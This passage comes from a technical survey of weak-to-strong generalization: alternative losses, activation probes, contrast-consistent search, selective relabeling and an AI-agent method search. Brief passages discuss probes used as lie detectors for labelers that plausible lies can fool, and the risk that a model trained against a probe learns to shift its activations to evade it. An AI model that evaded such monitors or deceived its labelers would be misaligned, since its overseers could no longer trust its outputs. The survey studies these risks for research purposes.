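*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) swaps the two arguments and minimizes KL(f ‖ y), the reverse KL divergence. Mulgund and Pabbaraju's version of the misfit theorem requires the same order. Yao and colleagues independently prove the corresponding guarantee under the usual assumptions of convexity and realizability.

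They explain the practical benefit by what each divergence penalizes. The ordinary divergence is "mass-covering", meaning that it penalizes a student for giving little probability to any answer to which the supervisor gives some probability. The reverse divergence is "mode-seeking", so the student can concentrate on the supervisor's most likely answers and ignore the unlikely ones, where weak labels are least reliable.

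That explanation is most natural when there are many possible answers. On yes-or-no questions, both divergences are zero only when f equals y, but they differ in how strongly they push f toward y. This can be measured by the gradient with respect to the student's log-odds, log(f/(1 − f)), which is f − y for the ordinary loss and f(1 − f) times the student's log-odds minus the label's for reverse KL.

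| Student | Weak label | Ordinary pull | Reverse KL pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.4 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.96 |

Reverse KL barely changes a confident student when the supervisor is uncertain. It resembles the log-confidence loss in this way, but it never uses the student's answer as a label. When the supervisor is nearly certain, reverse KL can push the student toward the weak label more strongly than the ordinary loss does. Confident errors in the weak labels could therefore do more harm, and Yao and colleagues warn that the method may amplify extreme noise.

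They tested it on two public preference datasets, one about harmless responses and one about helpful ones, with the four GPT-2 models supervising one another. Reverse KL produced a more accurate student than ordinary KL in all 12 settings. A related loss, reverse cross-entropy, matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of the 12. On the harmlessness data, adding the confidence term gave a further modest gain, and combining it with reverse cross-entropy consistently did best. These models are tiny by current standards, and it is unclear whether the advantage holds for larger ones.

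Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, extended the comparison to a wider family of distance measures and deliberately corrupted some of the weak labels, replacing y with 1 − y. Without added noise, reverse KL and the Jeffreys divergence, which adds the two KL divergences together, tended to be slightly ahead of cross-entropy. With 10% to 40% of the labels inverted, the most robust was the squared Hellinger distance,

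(√y − √f)² + (√(1 − y) − √(1 − f))²,

which sometimes led the next-best loss by as much as 3 points.

The Hellinger distance is less sensitive to such labels than cross-entropy because it has a maximum. If the label is 0 and the student predicts 0.99, cross-entropy is 4.6, and if the student predicts 0.9999, it is 9.2. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few wrong labels can dominate training. The Hellinger distance is 1.80 in the first case and 1.98 in the second, and it never exceeds 2. Its gradient with respect to the student's logit also shrinks as the student becomes more certain of the opposite answer, while the gradient of cross-entropy approaches its maximum.

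Yao and colleagues still report gains over cross-entropy for some losses when half the labels are inverted. Those gains mean little, because the labels then carry no information about the answer and most of the students scored near or below chance.

The tests with moderate noise are also limited because labels inverted at random lack the systematic pattern of a supervisor's own errors. Burns and colleagues had tried another noise-robust loss, generalized cross-entropy, on real weak labels and found no improvement. The Hellinger distance also lost much of its advantage when Yao and colleagues added the confidence term. They attribute this to the term already reducing the effect of label noise.

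### What the gain depends on

OpenAI's results suggest that the log-confidence loss works best when the student is large and the supervisor is much weaker. The experiments cannot fully separate the effect of student size from that of α, because the largest students also trained with a higher α. Student size alone is evidently not enough, since the loss did little for large students whose supervisors were nearly as large.

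A large gap is not enough either. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* compared several losses on three of the same language datasets. The student was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the supervisor was either GPT-2 or a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The figures are PGRs. The last row uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another distance measure with a maximum.

| Loss | GPT-2: SciQ | GPT-2: BoolQ | GPT-2: CosmosQA | Qwen: SciQ | Qwen: BoolQ | Qwen: CosmosQA |
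|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Log-confidence | 0.61 | −0.11 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Product | 0.59 | −0.16 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Reverse KL | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.26 |

The log-confidence loss helped with both supervisors on SciQ, a set of science questions. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, it made the student worse than its GPT-2 supervisor, and the product loss did even more harm. Reverse KL looks more dependable because it beat plain training in all six columns, but its gains on SciQ were much smaller.

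GPT-2's accuracy was between 65% and 67% on all three datasets, and the ceilings were similar, so the size of the gap between them cannot explain why the results differ. A better predictor is how far the student leads its supervisor under plain training. With GPT-2 as supervisor, that lead was 13.2 points of accuracy on SciQ, 4.8 on CosmosQA and 1.0 on BoolQ. Switching to the log-confidence loss changed accuracy by +4.3, +1.4 and −3.7 points, respectively. This is consistent with the worked example. When a student has almost no lead, it is right in only slightly more than half of its disagreements with the supervisor, so making it more confident reinforces nearly as many mistakes as correct answers. The pattern is weaker with the Qwen supervisor, where the loss helped on BoolQ more than the student's small lead of 1.9 points would predict.

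Preference data fits this account too. OpenAI's students improved least over their supervisors on this data, and Burns and colleagues reported that the confidence method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data". The modest gain on public harmlessness data shows that improvement on preferences is sometimes possible. Wen and colleagues had a similar problem with Claude Sonnet 4. Their method used the strong model's own preferences to correct weak labels, but it produced no clear gain. They found that the base model's preferences between responses were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that a better way of asking the model, such as letting it reason before choosing, would have elicited stronger preferences.

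## Labels from probes on the strong model's activations

Finetuning on weak labels can change a model's internal features to fit the supervisor's mistakes. Training a probe doesn't change the model's weights, so the probe can reproduce a mistake only if the pretrained features already predict it. The probe's labels may therefore be more accurate than the weak labels it was trained on.

EleutherAI fitted its probes only to weak labels, using activations from layer 16 of 32 in the pretrained Llama 3 8B. It then applied each probe to an item's activations to get a new prediction for that item.

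The classifier relabels the same items whose weak labels it was trained on, so its predictions differ from those labels only if it cannot fit all of them. Each layer of Llama 3 8B outputs a vector of 4,096 numbers, and a linear classifier with that many weights can generally fit any labels on about 4,000 items. Without a constraint on its fit, it would return the weak labels of a small dataset unchanged. EleutherAI tried two kinds of probe, each with a setting that controls how closely it fits individual labels.

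### Nearest neighbors

A k-nearest-neighbors (kNN) probe, which has no weights to train, scores an item by averaging the weak labels of the k training items whose activations are most similar to its own.

Suppose ten items have the correct label "yes" and form two groups of five. Each item's five nearest neighbors, counting itself, are the members of its group. The weak labels are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 in group A, and 0.8, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in group B. The two groups are close together, and the next ten nearest items have the correct label "no" and an average weak label of 0.2.

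| k | New label in group A | New label in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

At k = 5, the vote corrects the isolated mistake in group A. In group B, where the supervisor made the same mistake on four similar items, the vote overturns the only correct label. Raising k to 10 corrects the errors in group B, because the labels in group A outweigh them. At k = 20, the vote includes items with the opposite answer, and all ten new labels are wrong. If k equaled the size of the training set, every item would get the same score and the AUC would be 0.5.

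A larger k makes each new label depend less on the supervisor's label for that item and more on how the strong model groups its inputs. Those groups may not separate correct answers from incorrect ones, because distance adds up differences along every direction in the activations. An item's neighbors may be other questions on the same subject, whether or not the proposed answers are right.

### Logistic regression

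A logistic probe computes a probability p = σ(w·a + b), where a is the activation vector, w holds one weight per entry, b is a constant and σ is the function that converts log-odds to probabilities. Training minimizes

average cross-entropy between p and the weak labels + λ‖w‖².

The second term is the L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. As in the earlier ridge regression example, it favors directions along which the activations vary a lot.

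A very large λ shrinks all the weights toward zero but, unlike a very large k, doesn't make the ranking meaningless. With yes-or-no labels, the weight vector then points from the average activation of the items labeled "no" to the average activation of those labeled "yes". If T and F are the average activations of truly correct and truly incorrect items, and the supervisor mislabels a random 20% of each, that direction is

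(0.8T + 0.2F) − (0.2T + 0.8F) = 0.6(T − F).

Random errors shorten the vector without changing its direction, so with enough data the probe ranks items exactly as it would have with true labels. Systematic errors can tilt the vector toward whatever feature misleads the supervisor. If the supervisor tends to accept long answers, the items labeled "yes" are longer on average, and the vector picks up a component for length. Burns and colleagues found the same in their experiments with simulated errors, which also used logistic regression on activations.

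### Three uses of a probe

EleutherAI used k = 50 for the kNN probe and a penalty of 0.01 for logistic regression, and tested the probes in three ways.

The probe can serve as the final classifier, answering the test items itself with no finetuning of the strong model. This is the most direct test of whether the probe's answers are accurate.

Probe-to-strong training finetunes the strong model on the probe's predictions for the training set instead of the supervisor's. The strong model can still improve on the probe, as it can on a weak supervisor, but it also inherits errors caused by the probe's limits.

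When the probe is used for filtering, the student trains on the original weak labels, minus the 10% of items on which the probe and supervisor disagree most. Even a good filter of this size raises label accuracy only modestly. Suppose 70% of the weak labels are correct. If every dropped label is wrong, accuracy rises to 78%. If half of them are wrong, it rises to 72%, and if fewer than 30% are wrong, it falls.

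EleutherAI also tried filtering with TopoFilter, an existing method for cleaning noisy labels. It links each item to its nearest neighbors, again with k = 50, and ignores links between items with different labels. For each label, it keeps only the largest connected group of items, a step called TopoCC. It then drops any remaining item if too many of its neighbors have a different label. The team adjusted the cutoff so that the method would remove 10% of the data, but on seven datasets TopoCC alone removed more than that.

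All three uses did worse overall than ordinary training on the weak labels. The probes gave poor results on many datasets but occasionally beat the strong student on others. Some PGRs were so low that EleutherAI's chart cuts them off.

The team also varied k, the penalty and the layer, and compared each probe's AUC with that of the weak labels, but other settings didn't help. On a few datasets the kNN probe kept improving beyond k = 50, but on most it got steadily worse as k grew. Logistic regression did best at a penalty of about 0.01, "when it works at all". Middle layers were slightly better than early or late ones.

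The decline with larger k indicates that, on most of these datasets, either the weak labels' errors were not mostly random or the activations did not group items by correctness. If both conditions had held, averaging over more neighbors should have helped, at least up to the size of the groups.

### What a probe on the base model misses

The linear-probe experiment by Burns and colleagues, described earlier, suggests a reason for these results. Even with true labels, a probe on the original strong model reached only 72% accuracy, against 82% for finetuning, so the probe was worse even without label errors. Both did worse with weak labels. When the strong model was first finetuned on weak labels, a probe trained on true labels reached 78%, closing 60% of the 10-point gap. EleutherAI's probes used activations from a model without this finetuning, while the student they were compared with had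 been finetuned on weak labels.

The two sets of experiments are not fully comparable. Burns and colleagues probed only the final activations, just before the layer that produces the output, and probes on a middle layer might have done better. They also used different models and measured accuracy instead of AUC.

Probes can generalize beyond their weak supervision. In another experiment, Burns and colleagues froze both models and trained only linear classifiers on top of them, using the small model's probe to supervise the large model's. The probes generalized in a similar pattern to finetuned models, though finetuning gave better results. In that experiment, both the supervisor and the student were limited to frozen features. EleutherAI finetuned its supervisor with LoRA, so its probes had to outperform a small model whose features had been adapted to the task.

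Burns and colleagues also tried fitting a linear probe to the frozen strong model and then finetuning all the layers from that starting point, to preserve the pretrained features. This didn't help either, as they found no improvement over ordinary finetuning.

### Finetuning first, probing second

Given the 78% result, Burns and colleagues propose reversing the order by first finetuning on the weak labels, to make the task more linear in the activations, and then applying a simpler probe-based method to the finetuned model. They compare this to work by Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), who found that a model finetuned on biased labels can give very biased outputs and still represent the intended concept well.

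However, the second stage in their experiment used true labels, which a developer in this situation lacks. The second stage needs information that the first did not have, so fitting the new probe to the same weak labels would probably add little. The student's output layer is already a linear classifier on its final activations, trained on those labels, and a new probe would mostly reproduce it.

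No published experiment appears to have tested the two-stage method without true labels. The closest experiment is in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024), which finetuned Llama 3 8B on weak labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B and then on a smaller set of true labels. Both stages used LoRA finetuning, so the experiment tested the order of the labels but not the probe.

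They asked how to divide a fixed budget if a true label costs $1 and a weak one $0.10. Averaged over five tasks, buying only weak labels was best for budgets of $64 or less. Between $256 and about $1,000, a mixture was better than either kind alone, and above that it was best to buy only true labels. The middle range fits the two-stage idea, in which the model first learns from cheap weak labels and a few true ones then correct the result.

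The benefit of training on weak labels first may shrink as models grow, because this stage adds little when a few true labels are enough. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, 256 or even 1,024 true labels did not reliably bring out what Llama 3 8B knew, but the same numbers brought out most of what Llama 3 70B knew. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's finetuning service accepts.

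### Fitting a probe without labels

Logical consistency could supply the missing information instead. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which fits a probe without labels. CCS looks for a direction in the activations that satisfies consistency properties of truth, such as a statement and its negation having opposite truth values. Burns also led the later OpenAI work.

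CCS first turns each question into a contrast pair, two texts that are identical except that one ends with "Yes" and the other with "No". For the question "Are cats mammals?", the first text is true and the second is false. The researcher records the model's activations for both.

The most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word, and a probe could satisfy every requirement below by detecting it. To prevent this, CCS computes the average activation of the "Yes" texts and subtracts it from each "Yes" text's activation, then does the same for the "No" texts. After this normalization, the two kinds of text no longer form separate clusters. The remaining differences should include the one between true and false, but as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out, the most salient of them may be something else.

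The probe is a weighted sum followed by σ, as in logistic regression. Let p⁺ be its probability that the "Yes" text is true and p⁻ its probability that the "No" text is true. Training minimizes the average over all pairs of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the confidence term pushes the smaller of the two toward zero. The confidence term alone would allow a probe that gives zero to every text. The table shows how they work together:

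| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

To answer a question, the probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and compares the result with 0.5.

The top two rows have the same loss although they give opposite answers. CCS can sort questions into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine the sign, meaning which group is "yes". Burns, Ye and colleagues scored both assignments against the true answers and reported the better one, so their figures assume that somebody supplies the sign. They also describe how logical conjunctions could in principle determine it. "A and B" can't be true more often than A alone, and a probe with the wrong sign would tend to violate that.

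Weak labels could also determine the sign of the CCS probe. Suppose the probe is right on 80% of items when its sign is correct, the weak labels are right on 60%, and their errors are independent. The two would agree on 56% of items if the sign is correct and on 44% if it is reversed. Over 1,000 items, this difference is far larger than chance variation. The supervisor would then contribute one bit for the whole training set instead of a label for every item, so its mistakes would have very little effect on the training labels.

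Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a logistic probe fitted with true labels. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of asking one model, UnifiedQA, directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. So activations can contain an answer that the output does not give, and probe-based labels depend on this.

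### Probes fitted to better labels

Several papers from 2026 train models using probes and report sizable gains. However, they trained their probes on true labels or with a much stronger grader, while EleutherAI used only the weak supervisor's labels.

The nearest match to probe-to-strong training is Galatolo and Beloucif's *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026). They fitted a linear probe to at most 500 pairs of responses labeled with human preferences, used it to label up to 50,000 more pairs, and trained the model on the resulting data. With another language model as the judge, models trained this way consistently beat models trained directly on the original pairs.

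The probe's labels were 57% to 62% accurate on HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless responses. Human annotators agree with one another about 63% of the time on that dataset, so some of the apparent errors may be noise in the reference labels. When the researchers asked five models of different sizes to judge the pairs of responses directly, the models were 47% to 51% accurate, so the preference was easier to read from the activations than from the models' answers.

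That advantage does not hold everywhere. With the same 500 labels and the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the researchers compared the probe with a classifier finetuned through LoRA:

| Method | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuned classifier | 56.5% | 85.5% | 57.2% |
| Linear probe | 57.7% | 75.3% | 62.1% |

On Nectar the probe scored about 10 points lower, the same margin by which the probe trailed finetuning in the OpenAI experiment. It scored higher on the other two datasets, probably because a simple classifier overfits less when labels are scarce. Galatolo and Beloucif had a few good labels and used the probe to extend them to many new items. EleutherAI's probes didn't have the advantage of scarce labels, because every item in their training set already had a weak label, which the probes were used to replace.

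Filtering also works better with a better-informed probe. *Getting the Parameters Right* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains models to fill in the parameters of software calls, such as the identifier of a network. It first finetunes a model on a small set of correct calls. A linear probe then learns to use the activations just before the model writes a value to predict whether that value will be correct. The finetuned model writes several candidate calls for each unlabeled instruction, and the method keeps the best one only if the probe's average score passes a threshold, typically 0.9 or 0.95. Finally, the original model trains on the initial correct calls and the ones that passed.

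Across five models and seven benchmarks, an average of 19.7% of calls were entirely correct before training, 51.6% after ordinary finetuning and 59.6% with the filtered additions. Some of the last gain may come from having more training data. The probe had an AUC of 0.986, compared with 0.914 for the model's own token probabilities, but the probe's accuracy dropped outside the dataset, model and sampling settings it was fitted to. Yu and colleagues therefore fit a new probe for each domain, which requires correct answers in each one.

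The trust filter of Uzunoğlu and colleagues relaxes that requirement. It is trained on true labels from a related dataset, so it needs none from the target task. The filter is a small network that uses the weak supervisor's activations, not the strong model's, to estimate whether each weak label is correct. On science and commonsense questions, 98% of the labels it kept from a small Qwen3 supervisor were correct. With a one-billion-parameter OLMo2 supervisor, training on the filtered labels brought the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 student to 80.9%, against 74.7% with randomly chosen weak labels and 81.2% with true ones. EleutherAI's filters relied on disagreement between the weak labels and a probe fitted to those same labels, which gave no independent evidence of which was right.

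A probe can also adjust weak labels instead of replacing or removing them. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) simulates a cheap labeler, such as a weaker model, that plausible lies can fool. A logistic probe at the strong model's middle layer serves as a lie detector, and its output changes the labeler's preferences before training. The labeler prefers a lie to a truthful response about 73% of the time when the detector misses the lie, and about 12% of the time when the detector flags it.

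In reinforcement learning, a probe can score new outputs throughout training. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes on Gemma 3 12B to reward the model for retracting or correcting false claims in its own text. The probes had learned to imitate the judgments of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, and cost about a ninetieth as much per judgment. The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model's own writing, and the rest came from the model revising claims that probes flagged as doubtful during use.

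A model trained against a probe may learn to change its activations so that the probe gives a high score, without improving its answers. Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model to make this harder. They saw no sign that the model had learned to evade the probes, but they warn that further training might change that. Probe-to-strong training avoids this risk because the developer computes every label before training the student, though the student can still learn the probe's mistakes.

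## Deciding example by example which label to trust

The log-confidence loss gives the strong model's own answer the same weight on every example. A developer could instead choose example by example, keeping the weak label where the supervisor is more likely to be right and using the strong model's answer elsewhere.

Choosing between the two labels example by example could improve the labels considerably. Suppose the weak labels are 70% correct, the strong model's answers are 75% correct, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 52.5% of items and both wrong on 7.5%, so they disagree on the other 40%. Picking the correct label in every disagreement would make the final labels 92.5% correct, and picking it in 70% of disagreements would make them 80.5% correct. Always picking the strong model's answer is already right in 56% of disagreements, so a rule is only useful if it beats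 that.

Shared errors limit how accurate any rule can be. If the two sources had the same accuracies as before but were both wrong on the same 20% of items, they would disagree on only 15%, and even a perfect rule for choosing between them would reach 80% accuracy.

### Does the strong model know the answer?

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li make the choice with a classifier that estimates whether the strong model can answer a given question. They call its output P(IK), for "probability that I know", a term from earlier work by Kadavath and colleagues (2022). The method has five steps:

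1. Ask the strong model questions from a dataset with known answers, and record which ones it gets right.
2. Add a small output layer to the strong model and train the whole network to predict from each question whether the model's answer was right.
3. On the target task, use the strong model's own answer as the label wherever P(IK) is above a threshold γ, which they set to 0.8.
4. Elsewhere, keep the weak label but smooth it over similar items.
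5. Finetune the strong model on the resulting labels. The classifier continues to train alongside it, with equal weight in the loss.

Each item asks, yes or no, whether a proposed answer to a question is correct. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, an item proposing "cancer" as the disease that occurs when the cell cycle is unregulated had a P(IK) of 99.6%. An item proposing "acid snow" as the product of nitrogen and sulfur oxides dissolving in rain had a P(IK) of 13.4%. All three of the paper's high-scoring examples propose a right answer, and all three low-scoring ones propose a wrong answer that is close to the right one. The classifier may be responding partly to whether the proposed answer is right, though six examples are too few to tell.

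The smoothed label for an item with weak label y is

smoothed label = α × y + (1 − α) × Σⱼ aⱼ × yⱼ,

where yⱼ is the current label of item j, either the strong model's own or the supervisor's. The weights aⱼ add up to 1 and depend on similarity:

aⱼ = exp(z·zⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(z·zₖ/τ).

Here z is the item's activation vector at the strong model's final layer. A small τ concentrates the weight on the most similar items. Lang, Huang and Li use α = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, and draw the similar items from the current training batch of 32.

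With α at 0.9, smoothing can move a label by at most 0.1. A weak label of 0.46 whose neighbors average 0.95 becomes 0.9 × 0.46 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.51, which is just enough to change the answer. A weak label of 0.3 can't rise above 0.37. Only labels between about 0.44 and 0.56 can cross 0.5, so the supervisor's confident mistakes remain unless the classifier assigns those items to the strong model.

The student was the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the classifier learned from ARC, a set of science questions with true answers. The table gives PGRs, and its middle row shows the best result among five alternative losses for each column, including the log-confidence loss.

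| Method | GPT-2: SciQ | GPT-2: BoolQ | GPT-2: CosmosQA | Qwen 1.8B: SciQ | Qwen 1.8B: BoolQ | Qwen 1.8B: CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Best alternative loss | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Selective method | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

The selective method came first in every column, while the second-best loss varied. On BoolQ with GPT-2 as the supervisor, it avoided the harm that the log-confidence loss had done, but the student still reached only 68.6% accuracy, against a ceiling of 89.9%. With the Qwen supervisor, the method beat the best alternative on BoolQ by a negligible 0.06 points of accuracy.

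### Where the gain comes from

The paper removes parts of the method one at a time, using the Qwen supervisor:

| Version | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Smoothing only, no classifier | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Joint training with the classifier, weak labels unchanged | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Selection without smoothing | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Full method | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

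In the third row, the student and classifier share a network, but the student still trains on every weak label. This version doesn't choose between labels, yet it achieves about three quarters of the full method's gain on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and a third on CosmosQA. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from training the shared network with true answers to science questions. On SciQ and BoolQ, this version's gain over plain training is larger than the drop from the full method to this version, which Lang, Huang and Li emphasize.

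Smoothing alone needs no true labels, and its effect on SciQ is surprisingly large given how little it changes each label. Accuracy rises from 88.1% to 89.9%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is under 10 points, so each point of accuracy adds about 0.1 to PGR. The paper gives no error bars.

The classifier needs true labels for training. This matters most on tasks that have none, because the classifier must then be trained on another dataset and still work on the new task. The table compares classifiers trained on the task itself with one trained only on ARC. The scores are AUCs for distinguishing questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong.

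| Task | Trained on the task | Trained on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| BoolQ (reading) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| CosmosQA (commonsense reading) | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Winogrande (commonsense) | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The paper describes this as a degree of generalization across tasks and difficulties. That description fits the top three rows, but on math the ARC classifier did no better than guessing. This failure would be hard to notice in practice, because measuring the classifier's accuracy requires true labels from the new task.

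### Other signs that a label is right

The supervisor's own confidence is the cheapest signal, and it is weak. Uzunoğlu and colleagues compared several ways of choosing weak labels from their one-billion-parameter OLMo2 supervisor for the 13-billion-parameter student:

| Labels kept | Student accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random sample | 74.7% |
| Those with the supervisor's highest confidence | 75.1% |
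| Those on which two supervisors agree | 76.7% |
| Highest confidence, after five example questions in the prompt | 77.9% |
| Those that a public reward model scores highest | 78.4% |
| Those that their trained filter scores highest | 80.9% |

The trained filter got worse when the format of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

Filtering changes which items the student sees as well as how accurate the labels are. In the chess experiments, the filter favored easier puzzles, and roughly 5% of the labels it kept were officially wrong. Correcting those labels didn't help the largest student, which scored 44.1% before and 43.6% after. True labels on randomly chosen puzzles gave only 39.9%, so the choice of puzzles must explain most of the filtered puzzles' advantage. Difficulty alone doesn't explain it, since randomly chosen puzzles of matching difficulty gave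 35.9% with weak labels.

Agreement is more informative when a developer has several supervisors. Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, train a model to judge individual steps of reasoning about genes. For each step they compute two scores:

- **Agreement among supervisors** is 1 minus the variance of their yes-or-no labels. With four supervisors it is 1 if all agree and 0.75 if they split evenly.
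- **Agreement in the neighborhood** is the average of that score over the 20 most similar steps.

The steps are divided into four groups by whether each of the two scores is high or low. The training procedure balances the groups or leaves some out, since steps with unanimous labels are often trivial. Chan and colleagues restrict the neighbors to steps about similar genes, because sentences with similar wording can be biologically unrelated. They report competitive results from fewer labeled steps. However, their supervisors saw the true final answer to each question while judging the steps, which makes the problem easier than the usual weak-to-strong one.

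No method of this kind can detect an error that all its sources share. Li and Cai prove a related limit for linear students when the developer gives each of several supervisors one fixed weight. The two worlds described earlier have identical unlabeled data, but the best weights for two supervisors are 5/8 and 3/8 in one world and the reverse in the other, so a developer cannot find the best weights from that data alone.

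A few true labels can be enough to decide how much weight to give each supervisor. With m supervisors, the best weights depend on at most m − 1 unknown numbers, however large the student's representation is. If the strong model's own labels count as a second supervisor, only one number is unknown. Deciding separately for each example which label to trust is a harder problem, which the theorem does not cover.

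True labels are also useful for deciding how strict a filter should be. Uzunoğlu and colleagues take a small labeled sample from the target task and use a standard inequality. If a threshold fixed in advance keeps n sample items, then with probability 1 − δ,

true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(log(1/δ) / 2n).

For instance, if the threshold keeps 500 sample items and 3% of them have wrong labels, the true error rate is below 8.5% with 95% confidence. In their test, the loosest threshold with this bound under 10% kept about 16% of the weak labels.

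### A search by AI agents

Wen and colleagues had nine AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 design such methods. Each agent could write code and train models in its own sandbox. It shared findings and code with the others, and submitted test-set predictions to a server that returned the PGR. The agents had no access to the true labels. Each one started from a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the data or using interpretability tools. When the researchers omitted these directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made less progress.

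The task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred. Training pairs came from the public datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Test pairs came from those datasets and from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. As before, Qwen1.5 0.5B supervised Qwen3 4B.

The human-tuned methods, which peaked at a PGR of 0.23, were:

- plain training
- training only on confident weak labels
- unsupervised elicitation
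- training the strong model to write critiques that help the supervisor judge

The agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The published case studies don't describe the method that reached this score, and the best one they do describe scored 0.93. Three of the case studies cover methods that weigh the weak label against the strong model's prediction for each example.

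### Combining two opinions with Bayes' rule

A method called EM Posterior, with a PGR of 0.78, computes a new soft label for each pair of responses, A and B. (EM stands for expectation-maximization, a procedure that alternates between estimating hidden values and refitting a model to them.)

The method takes its prior from the strong model before finetuning. It shows the model the pair of responses, A and B, under several prompt templates, each in both orders, and records how strongly the model favors A over B. Using both orders cancels any bias toward the response shown first.

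It then models the supervisor as a noisy channel that transmits the true answer with errors. The error rates vary with the supervisor's confidence, the strong model's average preference, how much that preference changes across templates, and whether the two models agree. (A strict noise model would omit the last of these, because it already contains the weak label that the model is meant to explain.)

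Suppose the strong model gives A an 80% chance of being better, while the weak label is B. If the supervisor is right on 90% of pairs like this one, the odds in favor of A are

(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.1 / 0.9) = 0.44,

which is a probability of 31%, so the weak label stands. If the supervisor is right on only 60% of such pairs, the odds are 4 × (0.4 / 0.6) = 2.67, or 73%, and the strong model's preference wins. The table adds a strong model with almost no preference:

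| Strong model's prior for A | Supervisor right 90% of the time | Supervisor right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 31% | 73% |
| 52% | 11% | 42% |

The method has no true labels from which to learn the supervisor's error rates, so it infers them from the strong model's priors. Say the supervisor chooses A on 62% of the pairs where the prior for A is 80%, and on 38% of the pairs where it is 20%. Let T be the rate at which it chooses A when A is better, and F the rate when B is better. Then

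0.8T + 0.2F = 0.62 and 0.2T + 0.8F = 0.38,

so T = 0.7 and F = 0.3, and the supervisor appears to be right 70% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the strong model's probabilities are accurate. If A is better on only 65% of the pairs where the prior is 80%, and on 35% of those where it is 20%, the same observations imply T = 0.9 and F = 0.1. An overconfident strong model would make a supervisor that is right 90% of the time look only 70% reliable, and the method would overrule it too often. Mistakes that the two models share have the opposite effect, because the method counts their agreement as evidence that the supervisor is right.

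The method then finetunes the strong model on the new labels, replaces the original model's preferences with the student's predictions, and recalculates the error rates and labels. It does this twice.

Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4, and the gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. They read Sonnet 4's weak preferences from a single output token. Those preferences correspond to the table's row with a prior of 52%, where the method chooses the weak label even when the supervisor is unreliable, so training on the resulting labels is close to plain training. Anthropic's announcement describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective one, but the technical post identifies it as the one that scored 0.78.

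### Keeping labels that fit the strong model's features

A method with a PGR of 0.75 leaves the weak labels unchanged and trains on only half of them. It records the strong model's activations for every item and adds up four scores, using weights to balance them:

- **Predictability.** A logistic probe trained on other items predicts this item's weak label.
- **Local agreement.** The item's nearest neighbors have the same weak label.
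- **Density.** The item has many close neighbors.
- **Moderate confidence.** The supervisor's probability is near 0.89 or 0.11. Very confident labels may reflect a shortcut, and very uncertain ones may be noise.

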